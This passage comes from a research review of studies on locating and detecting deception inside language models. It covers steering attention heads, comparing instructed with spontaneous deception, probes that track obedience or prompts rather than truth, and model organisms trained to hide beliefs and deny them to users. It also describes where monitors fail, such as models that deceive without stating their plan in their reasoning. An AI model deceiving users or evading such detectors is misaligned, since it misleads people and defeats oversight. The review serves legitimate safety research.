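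| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 48.2% | 20.6% | 11.4% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 30.7% | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 77.3% | 69.1% | 28.8% |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, and, impressively, heads chosen using a card game also affect a car sale. It is much less clear that patching them switches off deception.

One problem is that the experiment measures the probability of one exact sentence. If patching halves the probability of every token in a 20-token sentence, the whole sentence becomes about a million times less likely. But the model might replace "I haven't noticed any leaks" with "The engine is in great shape", which would mislead the buyer just as much.

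The honest continuation also differs from the original in content. If it begins "I should tell the buyer about the oil", patching in its activations gives the later layers information about a different sentence, and almost any different sentence should make the original wording less likely. The control suggests that this is a large part of the effect, since activations from deceptive sentences produced 69.1 of the 77.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

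Merrill and Srivastava report that honest continuations always had a larger effect than unrelated deceptive sentences. The difference is 34 percentage points for Qwen-7B and 28 for Qwen-14B, but only 10 for Llama-8B and 8 for GPT-OSS-20B. This difference is hard to interpret because the two sources differ in more than honesty. The honest continuation follows the same reasoning and may name a competing action, while the deceptive sentences come from other conversations.

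A fairer control would patch in another deceptive sentence that continues the same reasoning in different words. If that sentence lowered the probability as much as the honest continuation did, the heads would carry the content of the next sentence. If it had little effect, they would carry something closer to the choice between honesty and deception.

Another control adds to this doubt. In GPT-OSS-20B, pushing the selected heads in the average *deceptive* direction also reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence, by 50.6 per cent. So in that model, disturbing the heads can cause a large drop even when the push should raise the probability.

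The steering experiment avoids most of these problems because it measures what the model does. Merrill and Srivastava averaged the difference between honest and deceptive sentences at the selected heads in Qwen-7B, which should remove much of the content of any particular sentence. They added this direction while the model wrote its next 50 tokens, starting from ten points in each situation where deception was likely. The deception rate fell in every situation, and the average fell from 63.0 to 51.9 per cent.

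This is the better evidence that the heads contribute to unprompted deception, though it covers only one model and 50 starting points. The effect is modest, but Merrill and Srivastava regard it as a lower bound because the model could return to its deceptive plan once the steering stopped. Another possible explanation is that most of the mechanism is somewhere else. None of these studies tested the selected heads with everything else ablated, so the results don't show that those heads are strictly sufficient for deception or that the rest of the network is irrelevant to it.

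### Are instructed and spontaneous deception the same?

If instructed and spontaneous deception use the same parts of a model, researchers can study instructed deception, which is easier, and apply the results to spontaneous deception, which is more dangerous. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B. In half of the experiment, the prompt told the model to deceive the user. In the other half, it only described a situation with an incentive to deceive. Luikham distinguished fabrication, where the model makes something up, from omission, where it leaves out something important.

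Over the response tokens, the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. Unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.01. A similarity of 0.5 is substantial, but it corresponds to a 60-degree angle, and only about a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous cases correctly classified 98.0 per cent of instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed cases correctly classified 89.3 per cent of spontaneous ones, compared with 93.4 per cent for a probe trained on spontaneous cases. The difference was much larger when the probes also had to classify the type of deception. Those trained on instructed cases correctly identified only 16.4 per cent of spontaneous fabrications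 and 39.3 per cent of spontaneous omissions.

Yang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with classifiers that follow the activations from layer to layer. A classifier trained on explicit instructions to lie was 68 per cent accurate on role-play with an incentive to lie, where guessing would give 33 per cent. A classifier trained on the role-play was 76 per cent accurate on the explicit instructions.

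The instructed direction mostly worked better for steering. Luikham subtracted each direction from the activations and had another model score the responses for deception from 0 to 100.

| Prompt and type of deception | No steering | Instructed direction subtracted | Spontaneous direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instructed omission | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
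| Spontaneous fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Spontaneous omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |

Adding the directions had the opposite effect. Adding the instructed direction raised the score from 6.2 to 84.8 on prompts where the model rarely fabricated anything. These results support a contribution claim for both kinds of deception.

The model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so the figures for spontaneous fabrication need some caution. In those few cases, subtracting the instructed direction made 97 per cent of the responses honest, but subtracting random directions of the same size also made 35 per cent honest.

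The directions that steered best came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. At that token, the instructed and spontaneous directions were nearly perpendicular, with similarities of 0.052 and 0.008, yet steering with either one reduced both kinds of deception. Luikham gives these similarities for layer 35 but steered at layers 19 to 32, so the comparison isn't exact. If the directions are also nearly perpendicular in the steered layers, there are at least two separate ways to reduce deception in this model, and neither direction can be the only part that matters.

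Although the last prompt token was a good place to change the behaviour, a probe there could hardly detect spontaneous deception, with an accuracy of 53.0 per cent. Causal tracing was similarly a poor guide to where researchers could edit a fact.

### Probes that may be reading the instruction

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They trained it on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, then tested it on more realistic deception, such as the insider-trading scenario. They report that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses when set to flag 1 per cent of honest ones.

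In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the figure fell to 73.2 per cent. The probe would still be useful for choosing which responses to examine, but if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, at these rates it would raise about 14 false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

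Such a probe could learn to recognize the instruction to be dishonest instead of deception, because in its training data that instruction always comes with the label "deceptive". Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with personas who believe false things, such as a flat-earther. They had a model answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as these personas, and collected its true and false answers.

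At first, each answer kept its original prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the persona. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. In a separate test, they compared true but disobedient answers with false but obedient ones. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROC scores for Llama-3.3-70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false answers above true ones.

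| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney, asks "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski, new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions fell from good to slightly worse than chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The last column suggests that this happened because all three earlier probes tended to treat obedient answers as true. They presumably did so because honesty and obedience went together in their training data. This may also help explain why probes trained on instructed deception transferred less well in Luikham's experiment.

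The new probe did better because its training data included prompts that told the model to answer falsely, which separated telling the truth from following instructions. Its perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but its result with personas is a success. The persona result suggests that the model still represents what is true, in a form the probe can read, while it plays a flat-earther, as in the example with two recorded quantities.

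The new probe may still have untested weaknesses. On another model, Gemma 4, Cooney and colleagues' probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Something else must have caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues do not know what.

Even if this probe were perfect, it would detect only statements that the model represents as false, so it could miss a true statement that misleads. The probe's accuracy supports using it as a detector on the kinds of text tested, but it doesn't support any of the three claims.

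### Lies that come from training

The most worrying deceiver would be a model that learned during training to hide something. Researchers study this with model organisms, which are models they train to misbehave. An organism is a fair test of a lie detector only if it believes the opposite of what it writes. A model trained to call the sky green might have come to believe the sky is green, or might produce the sentence by reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

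So they trained 13 models of their own and used the models' reasoning text to check their beliefs. One model treats every user as a woman but hides this. It uses the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it says no, although its reasoning states that the user is female and that it should deny knowing.

They tested four detectors. Two were probes, the third used the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions, and the fourth had another language model read the reasoning text. They scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers. On lies that a prompt had requested, the first three detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the organisms, those three scored between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is chance, while the detector that reads the reasoning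 scored 0.82.

The small size of the models doesn't seem to be the reason. When 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters were asked to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. In an earlier benchmark, Liars' Bench, probes had also performed near chance in many settings, as had detectors based on answer probabilities. Cooney and colleagues cite a similarly poor result for a probe on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

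There are two obvious explanations. The detectors may have learned to recognize prompts that request a lie, and the organisms had no such prompt. Or lies that come from training may depend on different parts of the network than requested lies do. The persona experiments make the first explanation likely but don't rule out the second. To test the second, a researcher could find the heads behind requested lies in the model an organism was trained from, then ablate the same heads in the organism.

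The detector that reads the reasoning succeeded partly because Cooney and colleagues only used model organisms whose hidden beliefs were visible in that reasoning. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, warned in 2025 that later models might deceive people without writing down what they are hiding, and that a detector validated only on written plans might miss them.

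Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes but may still be useful alongside other auditing tools. Anthropic's experiment on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognizes tests is an example of this use, though it did not locate deception itself.

### Is there one thing to find?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop looking for a universal deception probe. Their best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose those probes after seeing the results, which exaggerates the benefit, but their tests on synthetic data suggest that the same gain is possible when the type is known in advance. Someone monitoring a model for unknown kinds of deception would not have that information.

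The results also depend on which examples researchers count as deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a popular test in which the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its character's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. In another test, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. Gemini maintained this even when questioned, and the researchers think the prompt may have changed what it believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, and a good lie detector should not flag it.

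Even with perfect examples, a detector would still need different cases of deception to have something in common inside the model. The same paper draws an analogy to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because each one can result from a general search for good moves. An opponent could still notice the pattern and use it to predict the program's play.

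The paper expresses doubt that language models work in exactly this way. The evidence for shared parts supports this doubt, since heads chosen on a card game affected other situations, and the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception overlapped. But a model that reasons about how to close a sale may sometimes conceal a defect for the same reason that it offers a discount. The shared parts could then belong to its pursuit of the sale, and an experiment that compares only deceptive and honest replies would not reveal this. Researchers would also have to test whether the same heads affect whether the model offers the discount.
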